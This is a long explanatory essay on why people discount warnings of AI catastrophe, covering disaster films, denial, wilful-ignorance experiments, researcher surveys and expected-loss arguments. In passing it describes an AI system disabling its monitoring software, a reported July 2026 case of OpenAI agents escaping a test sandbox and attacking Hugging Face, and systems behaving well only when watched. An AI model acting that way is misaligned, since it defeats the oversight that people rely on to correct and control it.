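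Neither change affected opinion in the sample as a whole. The people who had seen the most science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and even more opposed if they had just answered questions about films. The study didn't show participants any science fiction, so some of this may reflect the kind of person who watches a lot of it. But that is a weaker explanation for the extra opposition among fans who answered the film questions first, because the order of the questions had nothing to do with their tastes.

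People were about as likely to oppose "killer robots" as "autonomous weapons", which is some evidence against the claim that films discredit the danger. The "killer robots" label should have reduced opposition if sounding like a film made a threat ridiculous, and increased it if that made the threat frightening. Carpenter, writing about an earlier survey, concluded that people fear killer robots because the weapons themselves are scary, and that campaigners are channelling a concern the public already has.

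Autonomous weapons are easier to take seriously than human extinction because armies are already developing them. To test whether science fiction affects how people respond to warnings of AI catastrophe, researchers could give two groups the same warning, mention *The Terminator* to only one, and ask both how likely the danger is and whether they would sign a petition about it.

In an experiment by the psychologist Markus Appel and his colleagues, people watched a full-length film, either one with a humanoid robot in a main role or an unrelated one. The robot film left people with a clearer idea of what humanoid robots are, and those with a clearer idea also tended to associate such robots more closely with themselves. This suggests that people use fiction to make sense of unfamiliar technology, whether or not the fiction is accurate.

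### What disaster films did to their audiences

The best measurements of what a film does to people's sense of danger come from films about other disasters.

About 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, on 20 November 1983. Commentators expected it to transform public opinion. William Adams and his colleagues compared national opinion before and after the broadcast and found little change, hence the subtitle of their 1986 paper, "The Unexpected Results of a Televised Drama". One reason may be that most viewers already believed a nuclear war would be horrific. President Reagan, who saw the film in advance, wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed", but nobody can measure how much the film affected his later policy.

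*The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), in which climate change brings on an ice age within days, had a clearer effect. Anthony Leiserowitz surveyed Americans in the weeks after its release and found that 83 per cent of those who had seen it were somewhat or very concerned about global warming, compared with 72 per cent of those who had not. Viewers may have been more concerned to begin with, although Leiserowitz tried to adjust for differences between the groups. Agar and Vilaça are probably right that the film raised concern, but it did so mainly among the people who watched it. Only about a tenth of American adults saw it in a cinema, so even an 11-point effect on them would have moved the national figure by about one point.

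In a British study of the same film, Thomas Lowe and his colleagues found that people came out more concerned about climate change and keener to act on it, but thought it less likely to cause extreme events. Viewers had trouble telling which parts were science. The study is the closest thing to experimental evidence that an implausible film can discredit a real danger, though even this film left its audience more worried.

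A film about AI may have difficulty persuading the public. *The Day After Tomorrow* exaggerated a process that scientists could describe, so doubtful viewers could look up what scientists actually expected. Viewers who doubt a film about AI will find that experts disagree about almost everything in it.

These effects may not last. Rachel Howell followed people who had seen *The Age of Stupid* (2009), a British film that mixes documentary with a story set in a ruined 2055. Just after seeing it, they were more concerned, more motivated to act and more confident that they could make a difference. When she contacted them again 10 to 14 weeks later, the increases had disappeared.

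Most of these studies rely on what people say about themselves, but the economist Grant Jacobsen looked at what people bought after the release of *An Inconvenient Truth* (2006), Al Gore's documentary on climate change. In the two months after its release, purchases of voluntary carbon offsets, which are payments to cancel out a person's own emissions, rose by about 50 per cent in areas within ten miles of a cinema showing the film, relative to areas further away. The film does seem to have made some people act, but there was little sign that they bought offsets again a year later.

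Netflix counted over 150 million hours of viewing in a single week for *Don't Look Up* (2021), the comet film that Max Tegmark compared with the response to AI. Viewing figures don't measure what people believed afterwards. The film's makers meant the comet to stand for climate change, but a viewer could easily conclude that politicians and television presenters are idiots without thinking about the climate at all. Viewers had to make the connection themselves before the film could make them more worried about climate change, let alone AI.

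*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a documentary about AI, premiered at the Sundance festival and opened in cinemas on 27 March 2026, according to Tallerico's *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review* (2026). Tristan Harris, a technology campaigner who appears in it, has compared it with *The Day After*, as Netflix Junkie's *The Next ‘Social Dilemma’?* (2026) reports. Techdirt's hostile article *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance* complains that the film gradually adopts his view and ends with a QR code directing viewers to a website.

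No published study appears to have measured how the film affected its viewers, but Jacobsen's method would suit that question well. Researchers could compare letters to Congress about AI, or donations to groups that campaign on it, from towns where the film was showing with those from similar towns where it was not. They would need to repeat the comparison a year later.

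## How much of the response is denial or wilful ignorance?

Few people deny the danger outright. Most Americans tell pollsters that AI might destroy humanity, so if they are in denial, they must accept the danger but ignore their responsibility to act on it. That kind of denial fits the polls well, but so do explanations that involve no denial, such as being busy or doubting that a letter to Congress would help.

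In experiments on wilful ignorance, about four in ten people avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others. But most of those experiments involved small sums of money, so they are only indirect evidence about how the public responds to AI risk.

### Three forms of denial

In *States of Denial*, Stanley Cohen (2001) tried to explain why people who learn of terrible suffering so often carry on as if they had not. Cohen was a sociologist who grew up in South Africa under apartheid. In the early 1990s he helped an Israeli human rights group document the torture of Palestinian detainees. The media reproduced drawings of the methods and people began to discuss torture openly, but policy and public opinion hardly changed.

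He sorted denial by what exactly the person denies:

- **Literal denial** rejects the fact itself. For example, someone insists that no serious scientist thinks AI could cause human extinction, although Hinton and Bengio have both said that it could.
- **Interpretive denial** accepts the fact but gives it a different meaning. Suppose an AI system disables the software that monitors it, and the company that built it calls this a "configuration issue".
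- **Implicatory denial** accepts the fact and its usual meaning, but not what follows from them. Denise, the school-bus dispatcher, might stand by her estimate of one in ten and tell herself that it's someone else's job to deal with the danger.

Cohen points out that calling someone's ignorance "denial" makes sense only if they know the thing they claim not to know. Nobody knows that an AI catastrophe is coming, so a person who says it won't happen may simply disagree. The term "literal denial" better fits the rejection of facts that anyone can check, such as who signed the extinction statement.

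Implicatory denial fits the polls best. In June 2026, a quarter of American voters thought that AI would probably end humanity but did not rank AI among their top two issues. The sociologist Kari Norgaard described a similar pattern in how a Norwegian town responded to climate change.

A low ranking doesn't prove denial, though. Cohen accepts that a person who sees a mugging on the underground may be right not to step in. He thinks it is different when people know what they can and should do, have the means to do it, and run no risk. Denise could write to her senator this evening at no risk, but she doesn't know what to ask for. The people who warn her disagree about whether governments should pause AI, regulate it or pay for more safety research, and she has no good way to tell which would help.

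Cohen also warns that silence can look like indifference in people who care intensely.

### Russell's catalogue

AI experts have provided more obvious examples of evasion than the public has. In *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell collects the replies he has heard from colleagues and commentators when he raises the danger. Some are plainly bad, such as the argument that superhuman AI is nothing to worry about because calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world. Others change the subject by asking about AI's benefits, or claim that nobody can control research anyway.

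The best-known reply comes from the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell answers that if astronomers found an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would say it was too soon to start working on the problem. He also lists remedies people suggest after a moment's thought, such as switching the machine off or keeping it in a sealed box.

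In Cohen's terms, the calculator argument is literal denial. The Mars comparison is implicatory denial, because it allows that the danger might be real one day but denies that anyone needs to act now. Russell is right that the calculator argument fails, since a calculator can't make plans, but that doesn't show why someone made it. People often make bad arguments sincerely, especially about subjects they have only just started to think about. Ng's Mars comparison depends on how soon dangerous AI might arrive, and in the 2010s people could honestly think it was a very long way off.

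A person's own admission is better evidence of motive. PauseAI quotes an interview in which Bengio tried to explain why he and Hinton had taken so long to worry. He said it is hard for a person's ego to accept that decades of their work might be dangerous, and added, "I think that I didn't want to think too much about it". He was guessing about his past motives, which people often get wrong, but he had no obvious reason to make himself look worse. His explanation doesn't apply to Denise, who has no career in AI to protect.

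### An experiment with six dollars

Wilful ignorance means avoiding available information because knowing it would be unpleasant or would create a duty to act. In one of Cohen's examples, villagers who had lived near the Mauthausen concentration camp told a historian forty years later that they had seen the smoke and heard the rumours but had not asked many questions.

The standard experiment on wilful ignorance comes from Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*. It works like this:

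1. One person, the decider, chooses between option A, which pays the decider $6, and option B, which pays $5. The choice also sets the pay of a second person, the recipient, who has no say.
2. In the comparison group, deciders can see what the recipient will get: $1 under A and $5 under B.
3. In the other group, the recipient's pay is hidden. It may be the same as in the comparison group, or it may be the other way round, with $5 under A and $1 under B. Each is equally likely.
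4. Deciders in this second group can find out which it is by clicking a button, which costs nothing. They can also choose A or B without clicking.

In the comparison group, only 26 per cent took the selfish option, A, so about three-quarters of people seemed willing to give up a dollar to get a stranger four more. People who felt that way should have clicked the button, but *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, a review by Grossman and Hua (2025), reports that 44 per cent of the second group didn't. Both that review and *Seemingly altruistic behavior and strategic ignorance in a dictator game* report that the share choosing A when it hurt the recipient rose to 63 per cent.

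Ignorance works as an excuse because, for a decider who hasn't clicked, A and B both give the recipient $3 on average (half of $1 plus half of $5), so taking the extra dollar seems to hurt nobody. A decider who clicked and then always chose the better option for the recipient would give the recipient $5 every time and still earn $5.50 on average. Choosing A without looking therefore gains the decider 50 cents and costs the recipient $2, on average.

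Dana and his colleagues concluded that many people are fair mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, either to others or to themselves. The original groups had only 19 and 32 deciders, but the result has held up well. *Exploiting moral wiggle room: Illusory preference for fairness? A comment* (Larson and Capra, 2009) confirmed it in a double-blind version, in which the experimenters couldn't connect choices to people. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people in experiments of this kind. It found that 40 per cent avoided the information, and that altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when people received it automatically.

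The 40 per cent is an average of very different results. In the 14 studies that Grossman and Hua compared, the share who stayed ignorant ranged from 16 to 73 per cent. That share fell sharply in one experiment when people had to choose whether to know, instead of staying ignorant unless they clicked, so some people probably weren't paying attention.

Others may be avoiding a hard decision. *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making* reports that 22.5 per cent of people avoided the information when dividing money between themselves and a charity. When their own money wasn't at stake and they had to choose between a fair division and a more efficient one, 20.4 per cent still avoided it. Selfishness can't explain the second figure, so it may not explain much of the first.

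### Skipping the news about AI

When Denise scrolls past a headline about AI and extinction, she avoids the details and perhaps a bad evening, but she doesn't keep herself ignorant of the danger, because she already knows the main claim. Her choice looks like that of a decider who doesn't click, but the button in the experiment gave a definite answer in a second. An article about AI takes ten minutes and ends with experts disagreeing.

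Denise also has less need of an excuse than the decider, who alone determined what the recipient got, because her use of a chatbot makes almost no difference to whether AI kills anyone. She could therefore be less likely to avoid the news, since reading it wouldn't make her feel responsible. But Grossman and Hua report that people in these experiments stayed ignorant more readily when the selfish choice was unlikely to hurt anyone, so her small influence could also make her more likely to avoid it.

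Campaigners mainly want political support from the public, so it matters whether wilful ignorance affects votes as well as private choices. *Expressive voting versus information avoidance* tested this with choices about climate change. People chose selfishly more often when the harm was hidden, both when deciding alone and when voting, but the size of the difference depended on the setting.

People also avoid frightening information even when it creates no duty to anyone else. Each child of someone with Huntington's disease, a fatal illness, has a 50 per cent chance of inheriting it. A genetic test gives a definite answer, but the economist Emily Oster and her colleagues found in 2013 that few people at risk took it before they had symptoms. Untested people made decisions, such as when to retire, as if they were healthy. They resemble people who accept that AI might kill them and go on paying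 into a pension. In both cases, though, it is sensible for people to plan for a long life if they have a good chance of having one.

In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, about 40 per cent of people across dozens of countries said they sometimes or often avoided the news. The most common reason was its effect on their mood, and about a fifth of those who avoided it said there was nothing they could do with the information. People who skip stories about AI may also be skipping most other bad news.

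Campaigners could encourage wilful ignorance by moralising. Vu suggests that moralistic messages have this effect because they threaten people's self-image, but adds that researchers should test the idea more systematically. If Vu is right, telling someone she should be ashamed of using a chatbot might only lead her to skip articles about chatbots.

### Fear of death

PauseAI thinks that denial of AI risk is partly denial of death. The idea goes back to the anthropologist Ernest Becker, who argued in *The Denial of Death* (1973) that much of human culture exists to protect people from the thought that they will die. In the 1980s the psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon turned this into terror management theory. According to the theory, people manage their fear of death by holding on to a worldview that will outlast them, such as a religion or a nation, and by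 feeling that they live up to its standards. The theory predicts that people will defend that worldview more strongly when something reminds them of death.

In a 1994 experiment, Greenberg and his colleagues asked American students to write about either their own death or a neutral subject. The students then read one essay that praised the United States and one that criticised it. Those who had written about death favoured the patriotic essay's writer more strongly than the others did. A 2010 meta-analysis of 277 experiments found a fairly strong average effect.

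But journals tend to publish positive results. For Many Labs 4, published in 2022, 17 laboratories repeated the 1994 experiment with 1,550 people. Some used a version designed with advice from the original researchers and others designed their own, but neither version produced the effect. Defenders of the theory complained that some laboratories had recruited too few people, but the result still makes the theory a weak basis for a claim about AI.

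Even if the effect were real, it wouldn't show that people deny the danger of AI. The theory predicts that a reminder of death makes people more loyal to their own values. A religious American could respond by dismissing the warning or by condemning AI companies for playing God.

### Defending the existing order

System justification theory, which John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji proposed in 1994, holds that people are motivated to see their society as fair and legitimate, sometimes even when it treats them badly. Someone with this motive might dismiss warnings about AI because the warnings imply that governments and large companies are risking everyone's lives.

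Steven Shepherd and Aaron Kay applied the theory to information avoidance in 2012. In five studies on energy, the environment and the economy, they found evidence that people who felt they didn't understand an issue felt more dependent on the government, which led them to trust it more and become keener to avoid learning about the issue. This could easily happen with AI, which is hard to understand and seems to be controlled by a few powerful people.

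The problem is the middle of the chain, which requires trust, and most Americans have little or none in the people who run AI companies. They might trust the government to control those companies, but faith in the companies themselves can hardly be why they ignore the danger. It is also unclear which side defenders of the existing order would take. AI companies are part of that order but promise to transform it, so people who like society as it is have a good reason to oppose them.

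### Enjoying the benefits

A simpler motive is that people like using AI and don't want a reason to stop. PauseAI describes this kind of conflict as cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that don't fit together. Someone who believes that technology serves people, that sensible adults are in charge and that their children will grow old has to give up at least one of these beliefs to accept the warning. It is less painful to dismiss the warning as attention-seeking by scientists or advertising by companies.

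That may happen, but it is also reasonable to suspect a company that sells AI of advertising. A person could come to suspect this through wishful thinking or from having watched companies advertise before.

Meat is a useful comparison because people enjoy it and know that producing it causes harm. A 2025 study by Bénédicte Droz and her colleagues examined whether eating meat makes people avoid information about that harm. The results were mixed, and Grossman and Hua note that the conclusions of such studies can depend on details of their design. Denise gets much less from her chatbot than many people get from meat, and nobody is asking her to give it up, so enjoyment probably gives her even less reason to avoid information about AI's harms.

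### Helplessness

Helplessness is the only one of these motives with some direct evidence from AI. For *Risk Denial in the Age of AI*, Meier, Fragnière and Dubosson (2026) interviewed 13 people in finance, technology, public administration and other fields. Most interviewees recognised risks such as lost jobs and lost privacy, but thought AI was inevitable and that they could do nothing about it. One asked, "Why expend the effort?" The researchers had expected to find people denying the risks.

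The study also included a small before-and-after survey. People rated eight statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 10 (strongly agree), then read one of three invented disasters: an AI system blacks out much of Europe, a bank's algorithm freezes poor customers' accounts, or an AI system leaks the medical and financial records of millions of people. They rated the statements again, read a related newspaper headline, and rated them a third time. The paper reports average scores for four of the eight:

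| Statement | Before | After the story | After the headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will improve my well-being | 4.67 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| AI is good for humanity | 4.67 | 3.33 | 3.67 |
| AI presents significant risks to privacy | 7.92 | 8.75 | 8.83 |
| Stricter regulation is necessary | 8.25 | 9.42 | 9.33 |

The first column is the most informative. It shows that these people already saw serious risks and wanted stricter rules before anyone tried to alarm them, so they had little left to deny.

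The later columns are much weaker evidence. Meier and colleagues chose people by convenience, had no comparison group, and used only frightening stories, so people could guess what they were supposed to feel. The averages are possible with 12 people giving whole-number ratings but not with 13, so one person's answers are probably missing. Of the four changes, only the one about whether AI is good for humanity would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for testing eight statements. The researchers acknowledge most of these limits and call their findings preliminary.

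None of the three stories involved extinction. The closest the study came to covering AI catastrophe was one of the eight statements, that AI poses no real threat to humanity, but the paper gives no result for it.

Helplessness is still a plausible explanation, and PauseAI offers it too, comparing the feeling to receiving a cancer diagnosis. But people can feel helpless without being in denial. Someone who believes that AI is dangerous and that nothing they do will change it has accepted the danger. They may be right about their own influence, since one letter among thousands rarely changes a law. The midterm votes against data centres suggest that people do act when someone gives them an easy way to, though many of those voters had reasons other than fear of catastrophe.

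### How to tell denial from disagreement

Researchers could separate these explanations by changing what it costs people to know about the danger or to act on it.

One way to measure wilful ignorance is to see whether people will pay to avoid information. In 2017 Ananda Ganguly and Joshua Tasoff offered students a test for two types of herpes and let them give up 10 dollars to avoid it. Most took the test, but about three times as many paid to avoid the result for the more serious type as for the other. For AI, researchers could assign people a summary of the evidence on catastrophe and let them pay a dollar to read about parking regulations instead. Both texts should take two minutes to read, so that nobody pays just to save time. Some people might pay because they find AI boring, so the researchers should also let people pay to avoid an equally technical text about something harmless. Wilful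 ignorance would show up as more people paying to avoid the AI text. If it came from fear of having to act, even more should pay when they know that a request for help will follow.

Researchers could also vary how much effort it takes to help, then ask people how likely they think a catastrophe is. Half would learn that helping means sending a ready-made letter, and the other half that it means attending weekly meetings for a year. The effort required doesn't affect the odds, so if the second group gave lower odds, some of them would be adjusting their beliefs to avoid the work. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay found something similar for climate change in a 2014 paper. Republicans were more willing to accept the science after reading about free-market solutions than after reading about regulation.

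A third is to ask people to sign a petition that takes ten seconds. The likely results differ by explanation:

| Why someone does nothing | Pays to avoid the AI summary | Gives lower odds when helping is hard | Signs a ten-second petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks the danger is tiny | No | No | Rarely |
| Has no time, or has more urgent worries | No | No | Often |
| Doesn't want to know | Yes | Perhaps | Only if asked directly |
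| Denies the danger to avoid effort | Perhaps | Yes | Often |
| Feels helpless | Perhaps | No | Only if signing seems likely to work |
| Accepts the danger but ignores its demands | No | No | Rarely, even if signing seems likely to work |

People might also refuse to sign because they disagree with the petition, so researchers should offer several, such as ones for a pause, independent inspections and more safety research. They should also tell some people, truthfully, that a legislator has promised to hold a hearing if enough constituents sign. This would meet Cohen's conditions fairly well, because those people would have a petition they agreed with, the means to sign it, no risk in signing, and a reason to think it would help. If Denise still refused to sign, and still put the chance of a catastrophe at one in ten, it would be fair to call her response implicatory denial.

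## Could giving the danger little weight be reasonable?

It could be reasonable to give the danger little weight, either because the arguments for it are weak or because one person can do almost nothing about it. Dismissing it completely is harder to defend, because about half of AI researchers, when asked for a number, put the chance of extinction or something comparably bad at 10 per cent or more. But only about 3 per cent of researchers name existential risk when asked what worries them most, so experts, like voters, can believe in the danger and still think mostly about other things.

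Any account of why people fail to believe a warning assumes that the warning is right. In 1941 the writer C. S. Lewis mocked this kind of assumption through an invented character, Ezekiel Bulver. As a boy, Bulver hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother reply that he only says so because he is a man. Bulver concludes that he never has to show that an opponent is wrong, only to explain how the opponent came to be so silly. If the true chance of an AI catastrophe were one in a billion, nobody would need denial or scope insensitivity to explain why people give it little thought.

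### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known version of the sceptical case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world as electricity did, but over decades. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Researchers can improve AI quickly, but hospitals, banks and armies adopt it slowly, especially where mistakes are expensive.
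2. The delay gives people time to see what goes wrong and to write rules.
3. A system does damage through the power it has, such as access to money or machinery, and people can limit that power.
4. Organisations don't trust a system with important decisions until it has handled small ones reliably. A machine foolish enough to turn the planet into paperclips would fail long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

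Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the risk is zero. In a September 2025 follow-up, they stressed that a normal technology can still be dangerous and unpredictable. Later that year they wrote a joint article with members of the *AI 2027* team, and the two sides agreed that AI able to do nearly all human work would not be a normal technology if companies deployed it soon. They disagree mainly about whether that will happen.

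The fourth step looks the weakest. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated environment during a test and attacked another company, Hugging Face, before anyone had trusted them with anything important. A system might also behave well on small tasks because it can tell that people are watching. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that OpenAI then invited outsiders to investigate, and that investigating accidents is how aviation became safe.

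Sceptics can also point out that the collapse of civilisation would not necessarily kill everyone. People live all over the planet, and some depend less on modern infrastructure than others. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore argues that an AI capable of devastating global institutions would need some further way to kill all the survivors. This is a good reason to consider extinction less likely than collapse, but a collapse caused by AI would still be a catastrophe.

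### Weak arguments and interested parties

Some critics object to the quality of the arguments. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. Some of the papers assumed that machines will become conscious, and many gave odds or dates that looked more exact than the evidence allowed. One, for example, suggested that a certain kind of AI system could reduce the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI to about 0.05 per cent. Almost none considered whether there would be enough chips, money or political support for AI to keep improving. An exception was the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that progress will run into physical limits and diminishing returns from research.

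These are fair criticisms, but they don't show that the danger is small. Stuart Russell's argument about switching a machine off requires the machine to have an objective but not to be conscious. False precision is as bad in a low estimate, such as 0.05 per cent, as in a high one. Bareis and colleagues kept to peer-reviewed papers, so they left out the books and blogs where, as they acknowledge, much of the debate takes place.

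A more hostile charge is that talk of extinction serves AI companies. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares them with the American cigarette makers who decided in 1953 to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. He argues that AI companies instead warn of future disasters, which makes present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small and lets the companies claim that only they can control what they have built. In September 2023, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the extinction warning in a speech and, seconds later, praised voluntary rules that the companies had designed.

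Kayser-Bril gives a plausible reason why executives might talk about extinction whether or not they believe in it. That justifies giving their word less weight, but it isn't evidence that the danger is small, and it doesn't explain why people with no company to promote say the same thing. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI of playing down how powerful their systems would become, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

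### What AI researchers say

Both sides cite surveys of AI researchers. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked researchers in 92 countries to name the one thing that most worried them about AI. They sorted 3,718 answers, all from June and July 2024, into about 50 categories, including these:

| Greatest worry | Share of researchers |
|---|---|
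| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Keeping AI aligned and under control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Harm to the environment | 1.3% |

Existential risk came 16th. O’Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology, in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense.

AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, got a very different result by asking for a probability. In its third survey, from 2023, it asked researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Half answered 5 per cent or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Some gave very high numbers, which raised the average to 16.2 per cent.

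The group ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median answer to the same question had doubled to 10 per cent, while the average had risen only to 18.3 per cent. The doubling probably exaggerates the change. Many people choose round numbers such as 5 or 10, so the median can jump from one to the other if a few people change their answers. Across several versions of the question in 2023, between a third and a half of researchers already gave 10 per cent or more, compared with 51 per cent in the fourth survey.

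O'Donovan's survey and the fourth AI Impacts survey were only about five months apart, so a change of mind is unlikely to explain the difference between 3 per cent and half. Most of it comes from the questions they asked. Suppose a researcher gives AI a 10 per cent chance of ending humanity but is certain that it is already filling the internet with lies. She will name misinformation if she can name only one worry, and she will answer "10 per cent" if someone asks for the odds. The 3 per cent figure therefore measures how many researchers put extinction first. It doesn't show that the other 97 per cent think extinction unlikely, just as the 4 per cent figure for privacy doesn't show that everyone else thinks privacy is safe.

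Karanam, who read and sorted most of the answers, notes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the group worried about controlling advanced AI was slightly larger than the 3 per cent who named existential risk, and that some of them may have meant the same danger. Even so, existential risk, control, disempowerment, advanced AI and general safety together come to at most 12 per cent.

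### How much the numbers mean

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 AI Impacts survey because he thought it was written from an "AI-doomer" perspective. For some of the questions, researchers had to assume that someone will build a machine better than people at every task, which many of them doubt. He told Scientific American that almost any answer could support an alarming conclusion under that assumption. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and regretted it, complained that the survey didn't specify how AI would cause extinction.

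The question that produced the 5 per cent figure contained no such assumption, so that part of Dietterich's objection doesn't apply to it. His doubt that most people who answer these surveys have carefully analysed the risk is more damaging, and another result from the fourth survey supports it. On average, researchers expected an even chance by 2042 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. But when AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation, the date was 2098. Since occupations consist of tasks, the answers should have been much closer. Researchers' forecasts about their own field differed by 56 years depending on how the question was put, so their estimates of the chance of extinction deserve little trust to the nearest 5 per cent.

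O'Donovan's results show a similar tension, since only 9 per cent of those researchers thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits. If half the field sincerely believed in a one-in-ten chance of losing everything, that share would probably be higher, unless researchers also expected enormous benefits. The comparison is rough, because the two surveys reached different people and only about one in ten of those invited answered the AI Impacts survey. But it suggests that many researchers are no more committed to their estimates than voters are to theirs.

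The definition of a catastrophe matters too. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts, given a list of 24 risks in late 2025, judged 18 of them more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe within five years if nothing changed. But a financial loss of more than 100 billion dollars counted as a catastrophe, so the result is weak evidence about the risk of extinction.

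In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI specialists gave a median chance of 3 per cent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events, gave 0.38 per cent. Their estimate is probably the best expert evidence for giving the danger little weight. However, they also gave AI about a 2 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The superforecasters' skill at predicting events such as elections and wars may not carry over to AI.

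### Biases that exaggerate the danger

Psychology can explain why people overestimate a danger as easily as why they underestimate it. For instance, repeatedly imagining a catastrophe or hearing detailed stories about it can make it seem more likely without any new evidence.

People were predicting the end of the world long before AI, often sincerely. Followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844, and some left their crops in the fields. Bareis and colleagues find an "almost messianic" confidence in some papers on AI, and the idea that humanity has little time left to act. The failure of past prophecies is a reason to be suspicious of new ones, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of extinction.

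Group loyalty also affects people who fear AI. They often work with others who fear it, and could lose friends or a job if they changed their minds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard, before hearing any speaker, put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5 per cent on average, compared with 16.2 per cent among AI researchers in 2023. The questions were slightly different, but most of the gap probably comes from who chose to attend. Researchers who chose a career in AI may have the opposite bias, since they have good reasons to hope that their work is safe.

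Nobody has measured how much each of these biases affects beliefs about AI, so we can't use them to judge whether the public worries too much or too little. Sceptics and believers can each list the other's biases without learning anything about AI.

### How unlikely is unlikely enough?

Even people who doubt the warnings have to decide how unlikely a disaster must be before they can safely ignore it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) argues that the worse the disaster, the lower that probability should be. Huw Price, a philosopher who co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, was responding to a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday.

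Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the day before that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's management aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers estimated the real rate at about one in 100. For AI, Price suggests a standard at least as strict as that of commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights. He concludes that the danger is worth investigating if it might be real, and that people should set it aside only if they are extremely sure it isn't.

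The aviation figure is hard to apply to AI because it is a risk per flight, and nobody knows what the equivalent of a flight would be. It could be one new model, one year, or the whole history of the technology. But even a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe would fail any of these standards, so the argument doesn't depend on the choice.

Price's reasoning rests on expected loss, which is the probability of a disaster multiplied by the harm it would do. Suppose a government has to choose between a flood wall and a programme to make AI safer, at the same price:

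- Without the wall, there is a 50 per cent chance of a flood that kills 10,000 people. The expected loss is 5,000 lives.
- Without the programme, there is a 0.1 per cent chance that AI kills all 8 billion people. The expected loss is 8 million lives.

An AI catastrophe is by far the larger danger, although it is 500 times less likely than the flood. But the government also needs to know what its money would achieve. If the wall cut the chance of a deadly flood from 50 to 10 per cent, it would save 4,000 lives on average. The AI programme would need to lower the chance of extinction by only one in 2 million to save as many, but no one could tell whether it had done so, had no effect or made matters slightly worse.

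The obvious objection is that this kind of reasoning can justify anything. A man could walk into the meeting and threaten to end humanity by magic unless the government gives him the money for the wall. The ministers might think there is only a one-in-a-million chance that he can do it. But one millionth of 8 billion lives is 8,000, twice the number the wall would save, so by this reasoning they should pay him. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007, although he is one of the people most worried about AI.

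The magician has no evidence, and he could just as easily end the world after being paid. The case for AI risk at least includes a mechanism, working systems and the judgement of leading scientists. If those scientists are right that the chance is several per cent, ordinary prudence is enough to justify taking it seriously, because people insure their houses against fires that are less likely than that. The objection succeeds only if the probability is tiny or invented.

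Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, since there are no past cases to count and no tested theory to calculate from. Geoffrey Hinton, who thinks a 10 per cent chance within a decade is not unreasonable, admits that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", as International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports. But an unknown probability isn't necessarily a low one. Price can accept that the numbers are poor and still ask for the danger to be studied, and Narayanan and Kapoor want research too. It is harder to agree on measures with greater drawbacks, such as a long pause in AI development. These would also delay whatever good AI might do, so a government would need better reasons for them than for research.

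### Leaving it to someone else

Denise, the school-bus dispatcher, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in ten, so she can't use the sceptics' arguments to excuse herself. Her defence is what economists now call rational inattention, which means leaving information alone when it would take more attention than it is worth. In 1957, for example, the economist Anthony Downs pointed out that one vote almost never decides an election, so it makes sense for most voters to know little about politics. Rational inattention differs from wilful ignorance because the person isn't trying to avoid an unpleasant truth or a duty.

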